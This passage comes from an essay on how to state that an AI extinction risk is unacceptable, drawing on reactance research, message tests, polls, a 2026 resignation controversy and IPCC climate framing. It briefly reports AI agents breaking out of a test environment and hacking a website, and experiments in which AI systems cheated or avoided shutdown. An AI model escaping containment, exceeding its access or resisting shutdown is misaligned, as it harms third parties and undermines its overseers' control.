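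Stephen Rains pooled 20 such studies, with almost 5,000 participants, in *The Nature of Psychological Reactance Revisited* (2013). He concluded that the anger and the objections are so intertwined that they are best treated as one reaction. His analysis is mainly about how reactance works and gives less guidance on how much damage a particular phrase does.

"Any reasonable person has to agree" is very close to what the residents would be saying if they called their limit a fact. But Dillard and Shen's forceful messages combined that claim with orders, and the orders alone might have annoyed the students. A speaker can make the claim without giving an order, or give an order without making the claim. "The risk is unacceptable, as anyone can see, but vote as you like" leaves the audience free to decide what to do but not what to think, while "I may be wrong about this, but you must stop" does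 the opposite. It isn't clear which would provoke more resistance. Another limitation is that students can decide for themselves whether to follow advice about their teeth, whereas most people who read about AI risk have no decision of their own to defend. Developers and investors do, so reactance would probably be stronger among them.

### Scientists who take sides

One remedy for a hidden value judgement is to state it openly. Scientists often worry that doing so will damage their credibility, and the evidence suggests that the effect depends on what they say and to whom.

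John Kotcher and colleagues (2017), in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, showed 1,235 Americans one of six statements by a fictitious climate scientist, ranging from a plain report of recent findings to an endorsement of a specific policy. Readers found him about equally credible in every case except when he called for more nuclear power stations, which lowered his credibility. Calling for limits on carbon dioxide from existing power plants, an equally specific policy, did not. This suggests that readers objected to the proposal rather than to the advocacy. None of the statements changed how much readers trusted climate scientists in general.

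A more partisan judgement can do more harm. For *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Floyd Zhang (2023) told some of his more than 4,000 American participants that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president. Trump supporters who learned this trusted the journal much less, were less likely to ask for its articles on vaccines, and trusted scientists in general somewhat less. Biden supporters' trust in the journal hardly rose. Endorsing a candidate is very different from setting a limit on risk, but AI policy may become partisan enough for the comparison to matter.

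In *Values in environmental research*, Kevin Elliott and colleagues (2017) describe two online experiments in which people read about a scientist who had reached a conclusion about bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics. In some versions, he also said whether he gave priority to public health or to economic growth. They found preliminary evidence that acknowledging values can lower a scientist's credibility, but the effect depended on whether readers shared those values and whether his conclusion went against them. People have a reason to believe a scientist who gives priority to growth and still finds the chemical dangerous.

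Daniel Hicks and Emilio Lobato repeated part of this work in *Values disclosures and trust in science* (2022). The clearest difference they found was that readers trusted the scientist more if he put public health first than if he put economic growth first, largely regardless of their own priorities. If that is right, openness about values favours some speakers over others. A safety researcher who says she cares most about preventing deaths might gain trust, while an equally honest engineer who says he cares most about prosperity might lose it. An advocate of faster development could reasonably object to a disclosure rule that disadvantages only his side, or he could respond by talking about the patients he hopes to save.

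### Whether openness can lower trust that scientists deserve

The philosopher Stephen John doubts that scientists should always be open. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), he argues roughly as follows. Non-experts have to rely on experts, and they do well to do so when the experts are competent and demand good evidence. But many people have a false picture of how good science works. They may think, for example, that real scientists never disagree, never choose how to present a graph and never let values affect their work. If scientists reveal what they actually do, these people will stop trusting research that deserves their trust. John's example is the climate scientists' emails that were stolen and published in 2009. The ordinary professional behaviour in them looked like fraud to many outsiders.

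If the pathologists who counted tumours in rats announced that they had considered harm to the public when classifying doubtful growths, some listeners would conclude that they had rigged the count. Those listeners might think so even if the pathologists had been as careful as possible.

One answer is that secrecy is risky. The officials in the vaccine experiments lost more trust when they had claimed certainty and the evidence then changed, and scientists whose values are exposed by stolen emails will probably fare worse than those who disclosed them in advance. John could reply that most value judgements in science never come out. Correcting the public's false picture of science would be a better long-term remedy, but it would take years, and officials in a pandemic cannot wait that long to speak.

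His argument supports much less secrecy about limits than about estimates. It depends on the expert knowing something that the listener needs and can't check. An engineer knows more than the residents about concrete, so they would lose something by distrusting her estimate. It is much less clear that she knows better than they do how much danger they should have to live with. If she hides that her verdict depends on a limit she chose, they may defer to her on a question they have at least as good a claim to decide.

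### The experiment nobody here has run

Researchers have directly tested how audiences respond to overstated certainty. Batteux and her colleagues, for example, varied how sure an official sounded, let events contradict her and measured the effect. None of the research on values has directly tested how audiences respond when a value judgement is stated as fact. Mettler and Mondak studied how people classify statements, Goodwin and Darley studied how people regard their own beliefs, and Kodapanakkal and her colleagues studied the difference between moral and practical arguments. Elliott's team and the replication by Hicks and Lobato come closest, because they compared scientists who did and did not disclose their values. But the scientist who did not disclose his values did not present a value judgement as a scientific result. Any prediction about how audiences respond to that claim is therefore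 an inference from these related questions or from the work on certainty.

A direct test would not be hard to design. Some readers would see "Research has established that this risk is unacceptable", and others "In our judgement, this risk is unacceptable". Both groups would then see the same estimate and the same limit. The second statement would have to be just as firm as the first, or the experiment would only measure the effect of confidence again. The researchers could separately vary whether the estimate came with a range, to distinguish the effect of the range from that of the wording. They would need about 400 people for each wording to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2, and about 1,600 for d = 0.1, which is closer to the effects Guo and her colleagues found.

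They should also measure willingness to compromise as well as trust, and include people who reject the limit, since supporters may like both versions. The most informative step would be to tell everyone afterwards that no research could have established the verdict without a judgement about how much risk is too much. If readers of the first version then trusted the speaker less, that would be equivalent to the official's mistake about the vaccine. If they didn't mind, a speaker would need a reason for honesty other than its effect on her audience.

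## What message tests and campaigns on AI risk have shown

Campaigners and researchers have tested many messages about AI risk, mostly to find out which topics, arguments or speakers work best. Their results give some idea of how people react to warnings of catastrophe, but are less useful for deciding how bluntly to deliver them, which advocates disagree about.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

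Critics of these warnings often say they distract from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the first half of 2024. Most were American, and 1,500 were British. Some read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read headlines about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

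People who read headlines about threats to humanity rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The evidence that the headlines distracted them from immediate harms was much weaker. In the second experiment, these readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after a correction for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many at the usual 5 per cent level would produce three or four false positives on average even if the headlines had no effect.

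Regardless of what they had read, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because existential harms include human extinction. Perhaps a ten-point scale is too narrow to show the difference, or people imagined something milder than extinction.

These results count against the claim that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or lost jobs. But some critics worry more about institutions, which have limited money and time. An experiment on individual readers can't show whether a legislature that holds hearings on extinction will hold fewer on discrimination.

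### Which messages people say would move them

A message can raise concern without leading people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition. The authors are campaigners who fear extinction and want the public to demand regulation. They wrote 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

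Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst, ranking last or second to last in most groups, though fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public".

The method can't establish that, because it only ranks messages against each other. Someone who found all 18 persuasive would still have had to pick some as the least compelling. Three messages are also a small sample of the possible messages on a theme, and one badly received message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. The results also rely on people's predictions of their own behaviour. In focus groups, participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own jobs with politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

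Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why messages about extinction did poorly: people avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they have no experience of anything like an AI takeover. They consider a counterexample, the 1983 film *The Day After*, which they credit with changing opinion on nuclear weapons. They answer that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. This is plausible, but their message test doesn't check any of the three explanations.

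Support for a policy also depends on the alternative. In a poll of 1,007 likely American voters for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 63 per cent chose a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21 per cent chose a ban when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. As with the dam, people were choosing between options, so a campaigner could accurately quote the first figure and an opponent the second.

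In the same poll, 82 per cent of respondents agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, a statement close to a verdict. That is a large majority for a value judgement, although people tend to agree with statements presented without a counterargument.

### Warnings from experts and executives

Two sets of tests suggest that citing how many experts are worried, as advocates often do, persuades fewer people than they might hope.

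AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans. Before and after reading one argument, participants gave their probability that very advanced AI would cause extinction or something close to it. Most of the arguments came from AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. One is that people will build highly capable systems that pursue their own goals, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and so lose control of the future. As a control, some participants read an argument that AI might contribute greatly to music production.

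In the first poll, which presented each argument with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their probability estimate and seven raised it. In the main poll of 500 people, which left out the counterarguments, 20 per cent (about 100 people) raised their estimate and 15 per cent (about 75) lowered it. A gap at least that large would occur about 6 per cent of the time if the arguments were equally likely to raise or lower people's estimates.

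Including the best objections seems to have reversed the effect, though the first poll was tiny. This may discourage a cautious speaker. But if the objections are good, people should lower their estimates, so the reversal is a failure only for a speaker whose sole aim is to alarm them.

The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates. One reader of the results suggested that it may have reassured participants, because the experts it cited put the chance of extinction at about 5 per cent, while participants had started with a median estimate of 11 per cent and a mean of 24 per cent. Participants also rated the control argument, a point about music, as the third most compelling of the eleven, which is a reason for caution about all the results. AI Impacts calls the polls "small and scrappy", and it would be unwise to base a campaign on them.

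In July and August 2026, the American research firm Engagious ran "dial tests", focus groups in which liberal and conservative men and women turned a dial as they listened to a speech to show how they felt about each part. The first script cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

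In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Details emerged before the second round, and the researchers replaced the three executives in the script with an account of the hack. The new script did far better. Most participants had not heard of the hack, and many were horrified.

An event may persuade people better than an authority does, but these results don't establish that, because Engagious published no sample size or scores and the researchers had also changed other parts of the script. For example, they had dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber and added an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. They also tested an opposing script, but they themselves call its arguments weak, so we can't infer much from its failure about how a good case for faster development would do.

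In the first round, participants supported six proposed policies, including a "kill switch" and compulsory reporting of incidents, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Advocates may be able to win support for such rules without convincing people that catastrophe is likely.

### A blunt book and its audience

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, states its claim bluntly in its title and became a bestseller in 2025. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, recalls in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that the *New York Times* reviewer likened the book to Scientology. Marcus's own review for the *Times Literary Supplement* was kinder. He values the book as a call to take AI risk seriously but finds its account of how AI would kill everyone unconvincing.

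Trippenbach and colleagues predicted that a message like the book's title would catch the public's attention, but that most people would then dismiss it because it reminds them of their own deaths. The book's sales fit the prediction about attention, but they don't show whether most people dismissed the message, since people also buy books they disagree with.

The Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares comes closer, because it measured opinions before and after an event about the book in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then Kestin questioned him and put counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 answered both surveys. Their mean estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, although 61 per cent did not change their answer.

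| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The 20 per cent in the last row is two people, and those who already knew the arguments had less reason to change their views in either direction, so the table is weak evidence that the case for alarm impresses only people who haven't heard the replies. The audience had chosen to attend, some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and no comparison group heard a milder talk. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers.

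Before the talk, 93 per cent of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but 57 per cent put the risk at 40 per cent or higher. So at least 36 per cent agreed with the value judgement while thinking humanity would probably survive. The share who strongly agreed rose from 73 per cent before the talk to 85 per cent after it.

### How plainly to speak

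None of these tests compared calling the risk from AI unacceptable as a matter of fact with calling it unacceptable in the speaker's own judgement, so advocates argue about which works better mostly from experience.

In the months before the book came out, Soares urged people who fear AI to say so as though their concern were obvious and sensible. He thinks someone who sounds ashamed of a belief teaches listeners to find it shameful. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, agreed that speakers shouldn't sound ashamed but objected to presenting the concern as obvious. He argued that if a speaker treats a contentious claim as obvious, listeners will wonder whether she is an ideologue or thinks they are idiots, and will feel less free to ask why she believes it. He prefers to state his concerns plainly and signal which ones people are likely to find harder to accept.

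An older forum post, *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, similarly argues that a speaker who overstates her certainty insults the audience and gives them an easy excuse to decide that she is the fool. This is also an opinion, though it fits the research on forceful messages and reactance.

Soares then clarified that he did not want anybody to feign certainty or condescend. He was criticising advocates who spend so long debating whether the chance of catastrophe is 25 or 90 per cent that they convey only doubt when a politician asks. He thinks most of them are sure that the race to build superintelligence is reckless, and should say so first.

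This argument is better than it may look, because a person can be surer of a verdict than of the estimate behind it. Someone whose limit is 1 per cent can be certain that the risk is too high without knowing whether it is 25 or 90 per cent. But her certainty then depends on the limit and on what she would do instead. One participant in the discussion, arguing from an estimate of about 25 per cent, said he could not honestly announce that the race should stop, because some ways of stopping it might make matters much worse. He compared people who make that announcement to Iranian leftists who rightly said that the Shah's regime should end but did not foresee what would replace it.

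The claim that AI development is unacceptable by any normal standard of risk management also drew an objection. The objector said that no normal standard exists for gambling with the future of humanity, just as none existed for Britain or America when they decided whether to enter the Second World War. A supporter of the claim could reply that if a 1 in 10,000 risk is too high for a dam, we hardly need a special standard to reject a 1 in 10 risk for the whole world. That reply has force, but it is an argument from analogy and doesn't establish a measured limit for AI.

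Another participant noticed that the sentences Soares recommended tended to use the first person, as in "I don't think humanity should be doing it". Those he disliked often assumed the listener's agreement, with phrases such as "we can all agree". If that is the real difference, speakers can be blunt and still be honest about their values. For example, "I think this is reckless and should stop" is blunt, but it is clearly a value judgement and not a scientific finding.

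### What happens in meetings with legislators

Soares bases his advice partly on his own meetings. He says that since 2023 elected officials and their staff have been far more receptive to talk of extinction than his colleagues expected, and that some colleagues who watched him have since become blunter, with what seem to him good results. However, he is reporting the success of a method he recommends, and he does not say how many officials were unmoved. Politicians who seem receptive in a meeting may also do nothing afterwards.

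A critic argued instead that officials have become more receptive almost entirely because AI has become more capable. Soares partly agrees, but gives as much credit to experiments in which AI systems cheated or avoided shutdown, and to the people who brought those results to Congress.

They also disagreed about SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares thinks the bill should have openly named the danger of extinction, and that leaving it out led politicians to think annual safety reports might be enough. The critic thinks a stronger bill would have lost support. Soares recalls saying at the time that a franker bill would be less likely to pass but would do more for the public debate, though he admits this may be hindsight. Both could therefore be right about the effects of a franker bill and still disagree about what the bill was for.

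### When 10 per cent reached the public

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from its rival Anthropic after about four months. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that they do believe this, and his own estimate of the chance was more than 10 per cent within the next decade. Coxon's post passed 150 million views within two days, according to Constantin (2026) in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*.

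The number was not new. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* points out that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, had long given 10 to 20 per cent, and that Amodei had given 25 per cent for things going "really, really badly". Inside an AI company, Axios explains, 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. But outsiders were now listening, and they heard it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

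Hubinger gave an estimate without setting a limit on acceptable risk, but his audience already had limits from aircraft, medicines and reactors, and 10 per cent is far above all of them. They could conclude that the risk was unacceptable without his saying so, which was reasonable if they took the estimate at face value. Many of them missed how uncertain the number was, and perhaps which systems it was about. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger* quotes a follow-up in which Hubinger called the risk from present models low and said that he was worried about superintelligence. Coxon drew the same distinction on CNN, saying "Right now there's no risk of extinction", according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

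Some headlines removed the speaker as well. Hubinger had written "I personally think", but the headline from the Turkish public broadcaster's TRT Haber, *Yapay zekanın "tüm insanları öldürebilme" ihtimali yüzde 10'dan fazla*, states as fact that the probability of AI being able to kill all humans is over 10 per cent. Only the article underneath explains that this is Hubinger's opinion. By contrast, the headline of HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* goes on to attribute the figure to an Anthropic researcher.

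### Three ways of disagreeing with the warning

Some critics disputed the estimate. The computer scientist Yann LeCun had "zero concerns" about extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). Marcus argued that even a superintelligent machine with a motive to kill people would need a way to kill the entire species, and that those who predict this have never explained it well and know little about war. In his title, Marcus denied that AI is going to kill everyone by 2030, but Coxon had written that its builders believe it "could". Marcus thought Coxon was well placed to report what people in the companies believe.

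Others rejected giving a number at all. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" and says a percentage makes guesswork look like mathematics. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* compares the figures to late-night talk in a student dormitory. This is a fair criticism of anyone who presents 10 per cent as a measurement, but it applies equally to anyone who presents zero as one. People also still have to decide what to do about a danger they can't quantify.

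People who roughly agreed on the size of the risk disagreed about whether it was acceptable. By Coxon's account, his colleagues at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed they had to build superintelligence because nobody else would do it responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that no one should launch "from a private company's Slack", objecting to who sets the limit on risk as well as to how high it is. Samuel Marks, another senior researcher at Anthropic, agreed that AI could cause extinction within a few years. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits ‘We Do Not Yet Have A Plan’* reports that he attributed the race to commercial incentives and competition from less careful developers. These pressures explain why companies carry on, but Coxon resigned over whether they justify doing so, and a better estimate of the risk might not settle that question.

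A third group attacked the speakers' motives. Axios reports that many saw Hubinger's post as "fear marketing" weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Talking Points Memo reports that critics, mostly left-leaning, dismissed the warnings as an attempt to scare people, while Marcus describes people apparently on the right calling Coxon a Democratic operative without real evidence. The marketing theory does not fit Coxon's finances well, since he left two months before he would have received any shares, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Big Technology adds that warnings which lead politicians to call for pauses are bad for sales, though it concedes that whistleblowing can lead to a good career.

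*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) answers three versions of the charge that warnings about AI risk are a corporate plot: that companies want to make their products sound powerful, distract people from present harms, or have smaller rivals regulated out of business. Alexander replies that researchers outside the companies are just as worried, and that the executives gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, though they could still be wrong.

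Marcus makes a different complaint, which doesn't depend on motives. He thinks a decade of talk about doom has made the AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more each time they hear it. If he is right, advocates of caution have a practical reason to change their message even if it is honest.

It is unknown how many of the people who saw Coxon's post believed it. In June, the AI Policy Institute had found that 56 per cent of likely voters were more concerned than excited about AI. Repeating that poll could show whether opinion has changed since, but the cause of any change would be hard to identify because the public heard Hubinger's estimate, Coxon's verdict and the news about Hugging Face within a few weeks of each other.

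## How to state that an AI risk is unacceptable

Hubinger gave the public an estimate without a limit. Governments did almost the opposite in the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change. They promised to keep greenhouse gases below the level that would cause "dangerous" interference with the climate, but did not specify that level or how to work it out. Climate scientists then had to decide how much of that question they should answer themselves, and people who speak publicly about AI risk now face a similar decision.

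### What climate scientists did with the word "dangerous"

In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, wrote that science could provide essential evidence for deciding what counts as dangerous climate change, but that such decisions are "value judgments determined through socio-political processes". It expected what counts as dangerous to vary between regions, partly because some can adapt more easily than others. The IPCC (2007) wrote that defining "dangerous" climate change "can only be partially supported by science".

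The scientists described five "reasons for concern" instead of naming a dangerous temperature. These were harm to unique systems such as coral reefs, extreme weather, the unequal distribution of harm, total harm worldwide, and large-scale events such as the collapse of an ice sheet. For each reason they drew a bar, which people called a "burning ember", that changes from white through yellow to red as warming increases.

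*Burning Embers* (Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues) explains that the scientists avoided green because it might suggest safety. For the 2007 assessment, the scientists listed seven criteria for choosing which concerns mattered most, including the size, timing and reversibility of the harm. They applied six and left the seventh, the importance of what was at risk, to policymakers.

Critics objected that even the colours depended too much on expert judgement, and the early assessments did not document how the scientists had decided where each colour should change to the next. The procedure has since become more formal. *Climate change risks illustrated by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Marbaix, Magnan et al., 2025) describes how experts now make individual assessments, share and discuss them over several rounds, and state how confident they are about each change of level. "High"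 risk, shown in red, means a risk of severe and widespread harm. It does not mean the risk is "too high", so a government can accept that reefs are at high risk while disputing how much to spend on saving them.

### How 2°C came to look like a scientific finding

In the late 1980s, an international advisory group called 2°C of warming an upper limit beyond which it expected the risk of grave damage to increase rapidly. The European Union's heads of government adopted 2°C as their limit in 2005, and the world's governments followed in the years after the 2009 Copenhagen conference.

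*A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* (Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues, 2016) observes that the public believes scientists identified 2°C as a safe limit. The paper calls this belief incorrect because "no scientific assessment ever defended or recommended a particular target". The advisory group came close to doing so, but it based its limit on a prediction about where risks would rise quickly, which doesn't establish that the risks below that point are acceptable.

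Knutti and colleagues compare choosing a warming target to agreeing on a speed limit. Scientists can report that a world 1°C warmer would have about six times as many very hot days, and a world 2°C warmer more than 20 times as many. These figures matter a great deal to the choice, but people still have to weigh the harm against the cost of preventing it. They also have to decide whose risk counts, because the same global average temperature could be safe for half the world and dangerous for the other half.

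The 2°C limit came to look scientific partly because policymakers, as Knutti and colleagues put it, "like to hide behind scientific evidence". Scientists rarely defended a number of their own in response, because the IPCC's mandate does not allow it to prescribe policy and individual scientists who entered the debate risked attacks on their reputations. By 2015 more than 100 countries supported a limit of 1.5°C. Anyone who thought scientists had discovered that 2°C was safe might have concluded that the scientists had been wrong, although much of the disagreement was about how much harm to accept.

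A simple limit can still be useful. *Controlled implosion of fossil industries and explosive renewables development*, a press release from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, argues in discussing the 2015 Paris Agreement that every national delegation could take a position on a temperature, which would have been hard with more complicated targets. This is a good reason to negotiate over a single number, whether or not anyone believes the number is a scientific finding.

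### Advocacy disguised as science

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. describes a related problem he calls "stealth issue advocacy", in which a scientist claims only to be reporting the science while using it to promote the policy she prefers. He does not object to scientists who campaign openly for a policy, whom he calls issue advocates. Scientists who want to help with a decision without campaigning can act as "honest brokers", who set out a range of options and explain what each would do.

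Pielke contrasts two kinds of dispute. If a tornado is approaching a building, everyone inside wants to survive, so information about its path largely settles what they should do. In a dispute over abortion, people with the same information disagree because their values conflict. Stealth advocates treat the second kind of dispute as if it were the first. Someone who says that a 10 per cent chance of extinction proves AI development must stop may think the probability settles the question, as the tornado's path does, but some of her listeners accept the 10 per cent and still want to go ahead.

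An honest broker cannot avoid value judgements altogether. If she offers a minister a choice between a ban, a ten-year pause and a one-year pause, she has left out the options of continuing at the current pace and speeding up. But she can explain why she chose those options and invite others to add to them.

### Two scientific panels on AI

Two international groups now do for AI some of what the IPCC does for the climate. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) carries out a mandate from governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit to produce evidence for decisions about general-purpose AI. It makes no specific policy recommendations. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. These are the two errors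 in Rudner's argument, and one can describe the dilemma without saying which error is worse.

The summary by Bengio and colleagues is not completely neutral, though. They hope that a clear understanding of the risks will allow institutions to act "in proportion to their severity and likelihood". A believer in the precautionary principle might reply that likelihood should count for very little when the possible harm is extinction.

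The United Nations has a separate panel of 40 experts from 37 countries, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its *Preliminary Report* came out in July 2026, with the central warning that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* quotes the panel's conclusion that the potential benefits are "enormous" and that rapid, unchecked deployment "presents considerable risks". "Considerable" leaves open whether the risks are worth taking. According to Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*, the panel also found that stronger independent evaluation and common standards "are needed" to keep AI safe. This can be read as a factual claim about what safety would require, although it sounds like a recommendation.

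The panel's two chairs went further in different ways. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes both from the press release. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, said science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Maria Ressa, a journalist, said the risks "are too high". Bengio described the state of knowledge, while Ressa judged whether the risks were acceptable. A listener can accept Bengio's claim and reject Ressa's judgement, since no engineer can guarantee that the dam will hold either. Anyone who calls AI unacceptable only because nobody can guarantee its safety is setting the limit for acceptable risk at zero.

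Ressa was entitled to judge the risks too high, but readers could easily mistake her judgement for one of the panel's findings. She told reporters that the panel had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The headline of dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* then attributed the phrase "too high" to the study, though the article quotes nobody using those words. If she had said "I think the risks are too high", that mistake would have been a little less likely.

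### Rewriting one sentence

"AI poses an unacceptable risk of extinction" has the same grammar as "the valley has a high risk of flooding", so readers can easily take it for a measurement. A speaker can make the same claim in five steps, each giving critics something specific to dispute.

| Step | What the speaker could say | What a critic could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Give the estimate and its source | "In AI Impacts' latest survey of researchers, the median answer was a 10 per cent chance that AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." | Whether those researchers are typical, or are any good at such forecasts |
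| Name the limit | "I would accept no more than 1 in 1,000." | Whether this is too strict or too lax |
| Give the reason for it | "Nobody could undo the harm, and most of the people at risk have not agreed to it, so I would keep to that limit even if it delayed new medicines." | How to weigh consent against deaths from delay |
| State the verdict as one's own | "I therefore think the risk is unacceptable, and that companies should not build more capable systems until they have reduced it." | Whether stopping would make things better |
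| Say who should decide | "That is my judgement, and elected governments should make the decision." | Whether governments are able to make it well |

The first step changes the claim, because the survey's question covered disempowerment as well as extinction. A speaker who means only extinction needs another source or her own estimate. Since the question gave no time frame, the speaker also has to state her limit on the total risk rather than the risk per year.

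Naming a limit also shows how much the verdict depends on the estimate. The survey figure is a hundred times her limit, so her verdict would stand even if the researchers had overstated the risk fiftyfold. With a limit of 5 per cent, she would have to change her verdict if they had overstated the risk threefold.

Some people prefer red lines to numerical limits, an approach that *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces partly to arms control and to the ethics of absolute constraints. A speaker with this view could say, "Nobody should build a machine that might escape human control, however unlikely a disaster is." That position is clear, but if she would reach the same verdict at a 0.01 per cent chance, she shouldn't cite a 10 per cent chance as if her verdict depended on it.

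### Versions for different speakers

A scientist should separate what her work supports from what she thinks as a citizen:

> "I put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at about 5 per cent, but some of my colleagues think it is below 1 per cent and others think it is above 25. I can't determine from my research how much risk is worth taking. Personally, I would accept no more than 0.1 per cent, because the people at risk haven't agreed to it. I think the risk is too high, but whether to accept it is a decision for Parliament."

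She could also stop after the second sentence, as the IPCC might, but her listeners would then compare 5 per cent with whatever limit came to mind, as Hubinger's listeners did.

A campaigner has less time and wants people to act:

> "Half the AI researchers who answered a recent survey saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI will wipe us out or permanently disempower us. I think even a one in a thousand chance is too high to take without asking us. We want a law that stops AI companies until they can show the risk is lower than that."

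A regulator may not need to give a personal verdict at all. Suppose a legislature had set a limit on the risk of extinction:

> "The law allows a risk of no more than 1 in 100,000 a year. The developer estimates 1 in 20,000, and our assessors found no reason to lower that figure. The risk is over the legal limit, so we are refusing permission. Parliament chose the limit, and its reasons are public."

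The regulator should still admit that 1 in 20,000 is an estimate that nobody can test directly. If the law told her only to prevent "unreasonable" risks, she would have to choose a limit and defend it, and the honest way to begin her statement would be with "in our judgement".

Somebody who thinks the risk is acceptable can follow the same steps:

> "I put the chance of extinction from AI at about 1 per cent. I would accept up to 2 per cent, because some 170,000 people die every day and I expect advanced AI to save many of them. So I think the risk is acceptable and companies should carry on. But everyone bears this risk, so elected governments should decide."

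His claim that AI will save many lives is a forecast, so it needs a source as much as the campaigner's 10 per cent does. A sceptic's version would be shorter. A sceptic who puts the chance of extinction below one in a million will reach the same verdict under almost any proposed limit, so he should focus on explaining his estimate and what would change his mind.

### Length, force and balance

The five sentences in the table come to about 100 words, or 40 seconds of speech, which is short enough for an interview or a hearing but too long for a placard. A speaker who has only one sentence can say, "I think even a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone is too much." This still states the limit and makes clear that it is hers, and she can give the estimate if somebody asks whether the chance is really that high. The word "unacceptable" alone does little harm on a placard, because few people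 expect a placard to report research, but it is more misleading in a scientific summary.

Other people will also shorten what she says. The Jerusalem Post's *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science* turned Bengio's statement about what science cannot guarantee into a warning about harm to science. One bad headline proves little, but it suggests avoiding sentences of the form "nobody can guarantee that X will not happen." It also makes sense to put "I think" and the number in the same clause, so that an editor is less likely to separate them.

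Campaigners can admit uncertainty about the size of a risk without sounding weak. "I don't know whether the chance is 1 per cent or 30 per cent, but I will oppose anything above 1 in 1,000" is forceful and avoids false precision. Conversely, someone might be confident that the chance is about 1 per cent but have no idea whether that is too high.

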